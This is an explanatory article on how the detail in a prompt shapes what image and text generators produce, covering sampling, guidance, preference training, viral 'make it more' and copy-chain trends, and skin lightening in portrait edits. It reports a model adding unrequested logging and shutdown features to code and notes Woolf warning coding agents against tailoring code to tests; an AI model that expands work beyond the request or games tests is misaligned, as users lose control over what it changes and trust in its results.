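# How the Detail of a Prompt Changes What Image and Text Generators Produce

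## What a prompt fixes and what it leaves to the model

Image and text generators are programs that produce pictures, prose or code from a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language along with any images or files the person provides. Some prompts are three words long and others run to several pages, but all of them leave some details open. For example, "a wedding cake" specifies the subject of a picture but not the number of tiers or the colour of the icing. The picture has to show icing of some colour, so the generator supplies one.

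A request is underspecified when several different outputs would satisfy it but the user wants only some of them. Nearly every prompt is underspecified to some degree. That is often harmless, since people use these systems partly to avoid deciding everything themselves. It matters when the user cares about a detail, such as the icing on a cake, but doesn't think to mention it.

### One output out of many

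A generator learns from a huge collection of text or images to assign probabilities to possible outputs given the prompt. This distribution is written p(output | prompt), where the bar means "given". Instead of looking up an answer, the generator draws one output from this distribution.

A language model treats the prompt as the opening of a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart blindly at a line cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. The token the dart hits joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next throw. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, a sequence of seven such tokens turns up in about one draw in 270, although no other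 single sequence is likelier. So the same prompt, sent twice, usually gives two different texts. Aboulalaâ adds that a high probability means "typical", not "correct". It also doesn't mean that the text is what the user had in mind.

Image generators sample a picture in two main ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the model uses at every step. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise changes. Many diffusion models also have a setting called guidance, which pushes the picture further towards features specific to the prompt. An image model built on a language model can instead produce the picture as a sequence of tokens, predicting each from the ones before it. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes GPT-4o's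 image generation, which works this way, from its older DALL·E, a diffusion model.

The distinction isn't always clear in practice. A sample image in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram that goes from tokens to a transformer (the network design behind language models), then to diffusion, and then to pixels. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) lists two kinds of hybrid. In Transfusion and BAGEL, one network handles both text and images but uses diffusion for the images. In Qwen-Image, a model that reads text and images passes its internal representation of the request to a separate diffusion model. Outsiders can't always tell which design they are using. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for example, describes the training data in general terms and omits the architecture.

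An image model's design affects how much of a prompt it can use. CLIP, a text encoder common in older image models, accepts at most 77 tokens. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) avoids this limit by processing text and image in a single transformer. *SeFi-Image* (2026), like the image model FLUX.2, uses a language model as its text encoder because language models handle long, complicated prompts better. When long prompts fail in an experiment on an older model, the result may therefore reflect the encoder's limits more than a general problem with long prompts.

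Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, studied when a diffusion model settles details that the prompt leaves out. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, one question was what colour the letter would be, and the Stable Diffusion model made it dark green. At step 6, the language model could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well. It became much better at colours, textures, clothing and hair in later steps. Its accuracy barely changed across the steps for details the prompt specified but tended to rise for those it didn't mention, which is consistent with the diffusion model settling the omitted details as it goes.

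### Defaults and where they come from

A model's default is what it does about a matter the prompt does not mention. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) notes that "a doctor" may keep producing a man in a white coat, and "a child" may come out smiling, outdoors and neatly dressed. The paper classes these defaults as hallucinations. It is fair to complain that a model so often shows the same kind of doctor, but the label seems harsh, since any picture of a doctor has to include details the prompt left out.

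In every picture, the model also fills in smaller details that the prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a one-sentence request for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship, which leaves the trophy, the uniforms and the lettering to the model. OpenAI ran it at three levels of a setting that controls planning. One trophy had a crown on it and another had a laurel wreath. At the highest level, the big sign was in the stands instead of in front of the players.

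Text generators have defaults too. One stock pattern in machine-written stories is a character called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traced it to 3,053 stories in the later-stage training data of one open model.

When a prompt leaves out a detail, the model's default is often what the user wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on requirements that prompts left out. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the requirement at least 98% of the time.

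Much of this comes from preference training, which trains a model to produce outputs that human or automated judges rate more highly. In a common version, people compare outputs, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. They then train the generator to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The judges' preferences can therefore become the generator's defaults.

For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces, half of which were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. Four of the five preference models tested also tended to favor more attractive faces. Training image generators against such models made the generated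 faces more attractive, younger and more female.

Preference models don't share one standard for a better image, so the style that training encourages depends on which one is used. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that training one image-repair model against the preference model HPSv2 produced excessively bright light, overly intricate detail and unnaturally vivid colours. Another preference model, PickScore, favoured dim light, few details and muted colours.

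Preference training can also narrow the range of answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use the term "default collapse" for a model whose answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. They accept that a narrow default can be useful if the user can override it. For example, a model may suggest a recipe with meat, but should switch when told that the user is vegan. They trained language models towards one side of value disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. That side soon dominated the answers to neutral prompts, and with more training the models also got worse at taking the other side when told to. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training mixes many aims. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can instead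 be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

A model sometimes follows its default even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of prompts for *IMPLICIT-Bench*. Each set describes one scene neutrally, with a stereotyped attribute, and with the opposite attribute. They chose scenes where the image model Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the figures describe hard cases. When all three neutral pictures of a scene showed the stereotype, asking for the stereotype worked 97% of the time and asking for the opposite worked 54% of the time. "A woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every picture they sampled. Adding a detail to a prompt shifts the probabilities, sometimes a long way, but does not guarantee that the detail will appear.

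### What "a long prompt" can contain

Suppose a parent wants to improve a photograph of two children on a sofa on a holiday evening. The only light comes from the bulbs on a tree, and both faces are half in shadow. The parent could add several different kinds of detail to the prompt.

An outcome instruction states what the finished result must be like, such as "both faces easy to see". A process instruction states the method the model must use, such as "raise the exposure one stop". A reason explains why someone wants the result, who it is for, or how they will use it, such as "a print for their grandmother". A preservation constraint states what an edit must leave unchanged, such as "leave the room as it is". An example is a sample of what the user wants, such as another photograph from the same evening with the right brightness.

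Length does not reveal which of these a prompt contains. Here are two requests of 26 words each:

- "Raise the exposure one stop, pull down the highlights, reduce noise at medium strength, warm the white balance slightly, then sharpen the edges and crop square."
- "Make both faces easy to see. This will be a small print for their grandmother. Leave their features, the clothes and the room as they are."

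The request that begins with exposure lists only steps, and a model could carry out every one and still leave the faces too dark because one stop wasn't enough. The request about the grandmother contains no steps, but it gives the model (or a person) a way to tell whether the edit worked. An experiment that compares "short" with "long" prompts without separating these two kinds of detail mixes several questions together.

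The reason for a request is the easiest detail to leave out of a prompt, because the person asking already knows it. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), researchers watched people edit their own photographs with AI and recorded 133 edit requests, along with the intention behind each. The requests included giving a boy a smiling face, and one recurring intention was to bring the photograph closer to the person's felt memory of the moment. A model that receives only the request has to guess the intention.

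The model may also receive words that the user never typed. Many applications have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the application's maker that the model reads before the user's request. Some products use prompt rewriting, which automatically expands or alters the user's prompt before generation. In *Lens* (2026), for instance, the rewriter's instructions allow it to add "reasonable visual details" but no important new objects. All these kinds of detail also matter for an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent may fill a gap in the request with an action, such as changing a file nobody mentioned.

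### The holiday portrait, four ways

Suppose the parent uploads the photograph and types "make this better". The results below are an illustration based on the meaning of the words, not on a test of any model.

A request to make a photograph "look nicer" leaves the model to choose what to change and by how much. The instructions for a photo-editing agent in *IEA* (2026) break the phrase down into exposure, colour, contrast and sharpness, followed by cropping, rotation and changes to objects. A slightly brighter photograph would satisfy the request, and so would one with studio lighting, smooth skin, a tidier sofa and snow falling outside the window.

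| Words added to "make this better" | What they rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only a result that looks worse | Light, colour, crop, faces, furniture, style |
| Outcome: "both faces easy to see, in natural colours" | Faces still in shadow; black and white; a heavy orange tint | Smoothed skin, new smiles, extra decorations |
| Reason: "it's a print for their grandmother" | Nothing outright, though a cartoon version or unrecognisable children become much less likely | How bright to go; whether to add a festive border |
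| Preservation: "keep their features, the clothes, the room and the framing" | Slimmer faces, new smiles, moved furniture, a tighter crop | Brightness and colour, including no change at all |

Unlike the other additions, the reason works only if the model infers something from it, for example that a grandmother wants to recognise the children and that a print needs to be bright enough to see without a lit screen behind it. The model might also respond to the same words by adding a greeting in gold letters. A reason can cover details the parent never thought to list, but the result then depends on what the model associates with grandmothers.

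An image editor can satisfy the preservation constraint perfectly by returning the original photograph. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) tested image editors on previews of cosmetic surgery. FLUX 3 had the best score for keeping the person recognisable, but on a facelift-style request it mostly returned the picture unchanged. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst made the strongest edits and had the lowest recognisability score. The opposite failure is over-editing, which means changing parts of an image, text or program that the request did not ask to change. A preservation constraint guards against over-editing, but the prompt also needs an outcome instruction to make sure the model changes something.

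Together, the three additions leave a fairly small set of pictures, in which the same two children sit in the same room, visible and naturally coloured. The parent still hasn't chosen how much of the tree's glow to keep. Adding more constraints doesn't always help, because "keep the lighting exactly as it is" would contradict the wish to see the faces. And since a prompt only shifts probabilities, OpenAI advises anyone who needs part of a picture to stay the same, pixel for pixel, to paste the approved edit into the original.

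This leaves two questions. The first is when more detail brings the output closer to what the user wants, and which kind of detail is responsible. The second is why a brief request sometimes produces too large a change, so that the dim photograph comes back lit like a film poster when a modest brightening would have satisfied the same words. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this, because if "make this better" merely left the amount of change open, the changes should be too small about as often as too large.

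## Reported cases of brief requests that produced exaggerated results

The best-known exaggerated AI pictures came from people who wanted exaggeration. In November 2023, ChatGPT users asked for ever spicier noodles and ever angrier frogs, and posted the results because they were absurd. These are cases of requested escalation, in which the user asks for more of some quality and gets it. Other reports describe less welcome results. In some, a user asks for a better picture and gets the model's default version of "better" instead of their own. Others describe accumulated drift, in which small changes add up over many rounds even though the user asked for no change.

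### "Make it more"

In autumn 2023, OpenAI added its image model DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT, so users could ask for changes to a picture in conversation. Know Your Meme's *Make It More AI Trend* (2023) traces the trend to 23 September, when an X user asked for a picture of the cartoon character Pepe the Frog and then kept asking for a "more rare" one. A month later, Rob Miles repeatedly told ChatGPT to make a picture of goldfish "more extreme" and "more radical". By about the fifth round, the water had disappeared and the goldfish were riding skateboards through space among meteor impacts.

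The trend took off on Reddit in late November. Justine Moore then reposted a Reddit user's series of ramen pictures, and her post reached 6 million views. According to Lifehacker, the series began with an ordinary bowl of ramen. The first request for something spicier added a lot of peppers, and the next set the bowl on fire in a hellish landscape. By the end, the ramen was shooting beams of fire into outer space. Moore, who had looked at dozens of these series, remarked that they "almost always end in space".

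ChatGPT's captions escalated too. One user asked for an adorable bunny and got one in a field of wildflowers. When the user asked for a happier bunny, the caption described a "very happy" one, and a round later "the happiest bunny imaginable". The user kept asking, and the bunny moved to a magical meadow. After the user complained that ChatGPT still didn't understand, the caption described "an entity that transcends the form of a rabbit", and the final caption described the entity as the only being in existence.

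A Lifehacker writer repeatedly asked ChatGPT to make a pictured cup of coffee hotter. At first it stopped after a couple of rounds, but the writer later got about five progressively hotter cups. Near the end, ChatGPT replied that a still image can show only so much heat and that it had "already maximized the visual cues", such as dense steam and a turbulent surface, but offered to try again. According to BGR's *ChatGPT 'Make It More' Trend Goes Viral*, which printed the whole message, the next two pictures looked like a nuclear bomb going off inside a cup.

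Very hot coffee steams but does little else that a camera could record. Once the steam is as thick as it can be, making the picture look hotter requires adding something other than coffee.

ChatGPT didn't always escalate, though. The same writer asked for a dog running through a field and then for a faster dog. ChatGPT made the dog faster once, but when the writer asked again, it replied that the dog was already fast. It also declined to improve on "the fastest dog in the world".

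These users asked for more, looked at the result and asked for more again. ChatGPT would have been ignoring them if it had stopped at a mildly spicy bowl of ramen. Some series are harder to classify, because the users chose the quality but not how the model showed it. One person kept asking for a "more delicious" cheeseburger and got increasingly extravagant ingredients, which is only one interpretation of "delicious". In *AI art gets even more bizarre in viral 'make it more' trend*, Fear notes that past a certain point a "cute" cat becomes slightly terrifying.

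### When the model's idea of "better" replaces the user's

In July 2023 Rona Wang, a 24-year-old MIT graduate, gave the image generator Playground AI a selfie in which she was smiling and wearing a red MIT sweatshirt, and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023) reports that the result was nearly identical to the selfie, except that Wang, who is Asian-American, had lighter skin and blue eyes.

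Playground AI changed Wang's apparent ethnicity, whereas a photographer given the same request might have suggested a jacket and a plain background. Wang could have told the generator to preserve details such as her eye colour, but few people would think to give a photographer that instruction.

Suhail Doshi, the company's founder, replied to her within two hours. He wrote that "the models aren't instructable like that" and would pick something generic based on the prompt. He also said that the product couldn't keep a person's face while restyling the picture. That explains why her face changed, but not why the generic face was white. When the Globe sent him questions, he replied by asking whether he should conclude that a dice is biased towards ones if he rolls it once and gets a one.

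He was right that one picture can't establish a bias, and Wang said the result might have been a blip. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of three newer image editors. Each editor received 20 requests for each of 84 portraits, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. The portraits were balanced by race, gender and age, and none of the 5,040 requests asked for a change of race or skin colour. Two AI models judged the results and found lighter skin in 62–71% of them, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of white people.

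The exact percentages deserve some caution because human raters, who looked at 500 of the edits, saw less lightening than the AI judges did. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the human averages were about 3.2 and the AI averages about 3.5 to 3.6. The human ratings still differed by race in the same direction. Many of the white portraits also came out lighter, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to brighten faces. Seo and colleagues tested different models three years later, so their results can't settle what happened to Wang's photograph, but they do make it harder to dismiss her result as chance.

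Abdullahi (2026), in *ChatGPT Image Editing Mistakes*, puts "Make this photo better" first in a list of prompts that ruin photos. According to Abdullahi, ChatGPT sometimes sharpens the picture too much, with harsh edges and unnatural contrast, and at other times changes the structure of a face or the atmosphere of the background. "Add something cool" can put neon effects into a simple street photo, and asking for a "photorealistic" picture can make skin unrealistically smooth. This is an advice article without any counts, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

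Abdullahi blames the vague wording. But a user in *How to preserve images during edits?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, had similar trouble with a more explicit request. The user wanted ChatGPT to redraw a game screenshot in morning light with the same layout, but ChatGPT frequently reinterpreted the scene. The prompt still included "Make it look better", along with the instruction to keep the layout, which should have limited the changes.

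### Copies that drift

In the spring of 2025, after ChatGPT had switched from DALL-E 3 to GPT-4o's image generation, people began asking it to copy images without changing them. Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025) dates the trend to 27 March, when an X user asked ChatGPT to recreate a photo of a friend. The copy looked synthetic and a bit off. The user then told ChatGPT to make an exact replica and "don't change a thing", fed the result back in, and repeated this 74 times. The friend was pale and curly-haired at the start, but the last picture showed a heavier, dark-skinned woman resting her head on her hands. The Daily Dot reports that one repost of the video reached 9.1 million views.

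A month later, a Reddit user did the same with a photo of the actor Dwayne Johnson, 101 times. In the resulting images, Johnson's lips turned blue, and then he became brightly coloured abstract art. TechRadar covered the chain as a trend "gone wrong", and Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* discussed a comparison with the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one person to the next.

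The comparison is apt because each new picture in such a chain is a copy of the previous copy. Suppose every copy is one level darker than its source, on the 0 to 255 scale that computers commonly use for brightness. Nobody would notice the difference between one picture and the next, but after 74 copies the picture would be 74 levels darker, more than a quarter of the whole scale. If each copy were instead one level darker or lighter at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical difference after 74 copies would be about nine levels. A long chain can therefore reveal a consistent bias that would be too small to notice in a single edit.

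Vague wording can't be the cause here, since "don't change a thing" is about as strict as an instruction to preserve an image can be. The friend's skin became darker, whereas Wang's became lighter, as did the skin in most of the edits that Seo and colleagues tested. Different models evidently don't shift every face towards the same appearance.

Repeated copying does not always transform an image. *How to do the 100x ChatGPT Image Trend*, a guide from the video-editing company Kapwing, describes a chain of 25 copies in which the last "wasn't drastically different from the original". Most of the visible change came in sudden jumps between copies, so the steady darkening in the example above is a simplification.

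Similar reports continued with GPT Image 2, an OpenAI image model from 2026. In *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user showed five pictures made in a row from the same prompt, with a pattern of visual flaws that grew stronger each time. The user thought the model was carrying over data from the earlier pictures. Another user in the thread made six images from one prompt through the API, which developers use to call the model from their own programs, and the quality did not decline. This is consistent with the problem coming from the ChatGPT conversation, but the two users were generating different pictures.

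### "Write better code"

In January 2025, data scientist Max Woolf tested whether repeated requests for improvement would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to write an exaggerated program. He asked for code that would generate a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and find the difference between the smallest and largest of those whose digits add up to 30. Claude's first program was correct and ran in 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times.

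Woolf also started again with a detailed prompt. He defined "fully optimized" code as using efficient algorithms, parallel processing where appropriate, good style and no code beyond what the problem needed. He asked Claude to plan the optimisations first and threatened a $100 fine for failure. In three of the follow-ups he said he had imposed the fine and asked for more optimisation. In the last he asked for a specific bug fix.

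| Round | After "write better code" | With the detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Correct; the baseline for speed | 59 times faster than the baseline |
| 1 | 2.7 times faster | 9.1 times faster; digit sums wrong |
| 2 | 5.1 times faster, after Woolf fixed errors | 65 times faster, after a fix; digit sums still wrong |
| 3 | 4.1 times faster; more bulky code | 100 times faster, after a fix; digit sums still wrong |
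| 4 | About 100 times faster; unrequested "enterprise" features | 95 times faster; correct |

The vague request produced a fourth revision that ran without errors in about 6 milliseconds. Woolf had wanted only a faster answer to a small puzzle, but the revision also included a system for logging performance data, a way to shut down gracefully if someone killed the program, and a formatted table of results. Willison (2025) commented that the improvements sometimes introduced new bugs and often leaned towards wordier, corporate-style code.

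This case combines more than one kind. Woolf asked for more each time, as the ramen fans did, but never said he had speed in mind. Claude made the code faster but also, by default, added features of professional software, which accumulated because each revision started from the previous one.

The detailed prompt produced most of the speed at once and kept the program far shorter, but it also led to a worse mistake. To gain speed, Claude added up the digits of a number in base 16 instead of in ordinary decimal. The decimal digits of 16, for example, add up to 7, but in base 16 the number is written "10", and those digits add up to 1. The program was very fast but computed the wrong sums until Woolf asked Claude to fix that specific error.

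Woolf's test is too small to show that detail reduces bloat but hurts correctness. Woolf ran one task once under each condition, and the detailed prompt differed in several ways at once. The follow-up to the detailed prompt, "Make it more optimized", was also a demand for escalation. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports a larger test, with 12 rounds and four models, in which code tended to grow while its correctness fell, although each round gave the model only its previous answer and not the original task.

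In early 2026, Woolf returned to the subject with newer models working as coding agents. Instead of asking for "better" code, he required every speed test to finish in 60% of its previous time or less. He told the agents not to tailor the code to the tests, and then to make the program's results match those of a trusted program. He reports consistent speed-ups of at least two to three times. Because the request was so different, this doesn't show whether newer models would still respond to "write better code" by adding a logging system.

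In July 2026, the startup TryAI gave four models simple drawing tools and had them copy the *Mona Lisa* and van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The models could inspect and revise their work any number of times. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that each of the eight final drawings scored lower for similarity to the original painting than an earlier version of the same drawing. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its *Mona Lisa* 22 times, but its best score came around the fifth attempt.

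The eight-out-of-eight result is partly what chance would produce. If the scores had varied at random over 22 reviews, the last would have been the best only about once in 22 tries. The better evidence is that Gemini's drawing got worse over the 17 reviews after its peak. Claude Fable 5 checked its copy 27 times, but its score barely changed after the fifth check, so the extra revisions were mostly wasted effort. These models had an exact target to copy, so a clear goal isn't enough to make a model stop at the right time.

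### What nobody counted

Someone who types "make this photo better" and gets a slightly brighter photo has no reason to post it, so the failures that spread are the striking ones. Their upvotes show how many people enjoyed them, not how many people tried similar edits. If users make a million edits, a failure rate of one in a thousand produces 1,000 strange pictures, and a rate of one in ten produces 100,000. A reader who has seen twenty of them online can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

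People also designed the copy chains to go wrong. Kapwing's guide advises readers to make as many copies as they can and, for quicker results, to start with a busy picture, which ChatGPT reproduces less consistently. This is sensible advice for making a funny video, but it means that the published chains overstate how much an ordinary copy changes.

Most of the reports also don't compare short requests with longer ones. Nobody in the Wang case sent the same selfie several times with each kind of request, so the case can't show that more words would have helped. The system itself may also have changed from week to week. Lifehacker's writer, who couldn't get DALL-E to make a fast dog look any faster, wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted it after the trend took off.

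The original model, DALL-E 3, is no longer available for checking through OpenAI. The company removed it from its API on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and Notebookcheck reported the end of the last remaining version later that year. OpenAI has also scheduled GPT Image 2, the subject of the complaints about growing visual flaws, for shutdown in February 2027. Newer models may well do better on some of these problems. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found ChatGPT Images 2.5 much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets recognisable, but this was an early impression and included no failure rate.

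## How generators amplify a vague request

Vagueness alone would make edits too timid about as often as too bold. The reported cases lean towards bold edits partly because people post selectively, but a generator can also push its outputs in one direction. Guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more likely. Preference training favours the outputs that judges liked, and judges tend to prefer familiar ones. Small errors also add up when the same picture goes through a model many times. All three effects can occur at once.

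### Guidance

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model's network estimates a score, which is the direction in which to change the noisy picture to make it more probable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to estimate the score both with and without a label such as "malamute", by deleting the label from some of the training examples. To make a picture, they combined the two estimates:

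combined score = unconditional score + w × (conditional score − unconditional score)

With w = 0 the model ignores the label or prompt, and with w = 1 it uses it in the ordinary way. Above 1, it overshoots. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their strength of 4 is w = 5 here.)

A score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If p(x) is the probability of picture x without the prompt and p(x|c) is its probability with prompt c, the combined score corresponds to a distribution proportional to:

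p(x)^(1−w) × p(x|c)^w

By Bayes' rule, this is also proportional to p(x) × p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the probability of the prompt given the picture. Suppose a viewer could guess the prompt from one picture with 90% confidence and from another with 60%. Other things being equal, ordinary sampling favours the first picture by a factor of 1.5. At w = 5, the factor is 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Guidance therefore strengthens the preference for pictures whose features clearly identify the prompt.

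For a quality that comes in degrees, such as contrast, this produces exaggeration. Suppose that contrast in pictures made without the prompt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the prompt moves the mean to 1. The logarithm of the guided distribution is then:

−(1−w)x²/2 − w(x−1)²/2 = −(x−w)²/2 + constant

That is a bell curve with mean w. At w = 5, the average picture moves five times as far as the prompt alone would move it. Only about one in 30,000 ordinary pictures for that prompt would have at least that much contrast.

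As Ho and Salimans raised the guidance in the original experiments, the pictures became less varied, and the strongly guided ones had saturated colours. They measured quality in two ways. One score compares the whole set of generated pictures with real photographs, and it was best at a w of 1.1 to 1.3. The other is higher when a classifier can label the pictures confidently, and it was still improving at w = 5, the highest value they tried.

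In an image editor, the estimate without the prompt can still use the user's photograph. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses an editing model whose unconditional estimate drops the instruction but keeps the picture. Guidance then multiplies the difference between the two estimates, which is the change due to the instruction. If the instruction is "make this better", guidance magnifies the improvement.

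The formula for the guided distribution only approximately describes what real samplers do. A sampler works through a series of noisy distributions, and adding noise to a distribution before raising it to a power gives a different result from adding it afterwards. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out an example with two bell curves centred on 0, where the variance is 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. At w = 5, the formula gives a variance of 0.33. A common sampler that adds fresh noise at every step gives about 0.22, and one that adds none gives 0.06. In the contrast example, the formula happens to be exactly right because both curves have the same width as the noise.

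A more serious objection is that the overshoot might appear only in toy examples with one or two dimensions, whereas a picture has many thousands. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, simulated two clusters of data and found a clear overshoot in two dimensions but practically none in 200. Once a sample is clearly heading towards one cluster, the estimates with and without the prompt agree, so guidance has no difference to multiply. That argument holds only if the clusters don't overlap. This seems reasonable for cats and lorries, but slightly brighter and slightly darker photographs don't form separate clusters, so I still expect overshoot in brightness.

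Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, studied a case closer to real pictures, in which the outputs for one prompt form several overlapping groups. They predicted mathematically that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each group and also draws the outputs towards a single prototype, the picture that the model would produce from zero noise. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX Klein, stronger guidance shifted pictures along the predicted directions but had no net effect along randomly chosen ones. For FLUX Klein, they also picked prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as two colours of flower. As guidance increased, more of the pictures matched the prototype's version, though some variety remained even at high settings.

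It is hard to say how much of this applies to a commercial product. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues list DALL-E 3, which made the increasingly spicy ramen images, among the models that use guidance. But many newer commercial models have no public description of their sampler, and users can't set w.

Guidance also multiplies only the difference the prompt makes, which varies from prompt to prompt. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) measured the gap between the estimates with and without the prompt at the start of generation, for 1,000 prompts. Prompts with a larger gap tended to give less varied pictures (a rank correlation of −0.4). If "make it better" has a small gap, five times that gap may still be small. Guidance also can't explain why "better" produces glossy skin and dramatic light.

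### Preference training

Preference training is a more likely source for that direction. Without any restraint, it would reduce the generator to the highest-scoring output for each prompt, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

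new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model that can make three kinds of edit, with β = 0.5:

| | Mild edit | Moderate edit | Dramatic edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
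| exp(reward/β) | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| New probability | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The dramatic edit's share of outputs rises from one in ten to two in three. A fairly modest preference for drama among the judges is enough to cause this. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into rewards, a one-point advantage means that judges choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. Training turns that preference into a 7.4-fold advantage.

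The result depends heavily on β and on the judges. With β = 2, the probability of the dramatic edit would rise only to 0.20. If the judges preferred restraint and the rewards were reversed, it would fall below 0.01. So preference training exaggerates a request only if the judges favour exaggerated outputs. The formula also describes the ideal end point of training, which real training only approximates.

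There is good evidence that preference models favour attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues found this bias and showed that a preference model can even override the prompt. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise in 20 steps to raise the score from the preference model HPSv2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the image model PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. This method searches for high-scoring pictures without retraining the generator, so it shows which pictures the preference model favours, but a trained generator may not go as far.

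In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) found the same problem beyond faces. They gave preference models pairs of pictures and a prompt for something other than conventional beauty. The models were poor at choosing the picture that fitted the prompt, and HPSv3 sometimes did worse than random guessing. Developers built several of these models on CLIP and BLIP, older models that mostly did better on the same test. That suggests the preference models could have understood the prompts, but that training on people's preferences taught them to score conventional beauty above a good match.

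A judge comparing two portraits of a stranger can't tell which looks more like her. The person who uploaded the photograph can tell, but the training data doesn't include that person's opinion.

### The pull of the typical

Judges also like what is familiar, at least in text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this is a major reason why trained language models keep giving the same answer, such as the same joke about coffee five times in a row. They model the reward as the real usefulness of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. Putting that into the preference-training formula gives:

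new probability ∝ original probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

Any α above zero makes common answers even more common. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, taken from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. People tended to rate the more typical answer in each pair as more helpful. The estimate is 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplies the probabilities. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this may be a sensible preference for answers that are easier to read.

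Besides a preference for the typical, training on instructions may make answers repetitive. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces such repetition to this training. When every option should have been equally likely, it found that more than 94% of calls gave the same one. In some cases the model's odds in favour of that option were over a million to one.

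Models can still produce less typical answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

### How a typical output can look extreme

A preference for typical outputs seems to work against exaggeration. If the same three edits are equally useful and α equals β, the exponent is 2, and squaring the original probabilities gives 0.78 for the mild edit, 0.20 for the moderate one and 0.02 for the dramatic one. If the judges also reward drama as before, the two preferences partly cancel, and the probabilities become 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35.

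But "typical" here means typical of the model's outputs for that prompt, whereas the user compares the result with the original photograph. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 10 and that the model's outputs for the prompt usually have a brightness of 7. A dim holiday picture at 2 comes back at 7, which is typical for the model but five points brighter than the original. A beach photograph at 9 would also come back at 7, so it would be darker.

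*Agent Banana* (2026) describes a gradual version of this in image editors. Over repeated edits, parts of a picture that the user never wanted to change drifted towards the generator's usual texture and style, though each version looked realistic.

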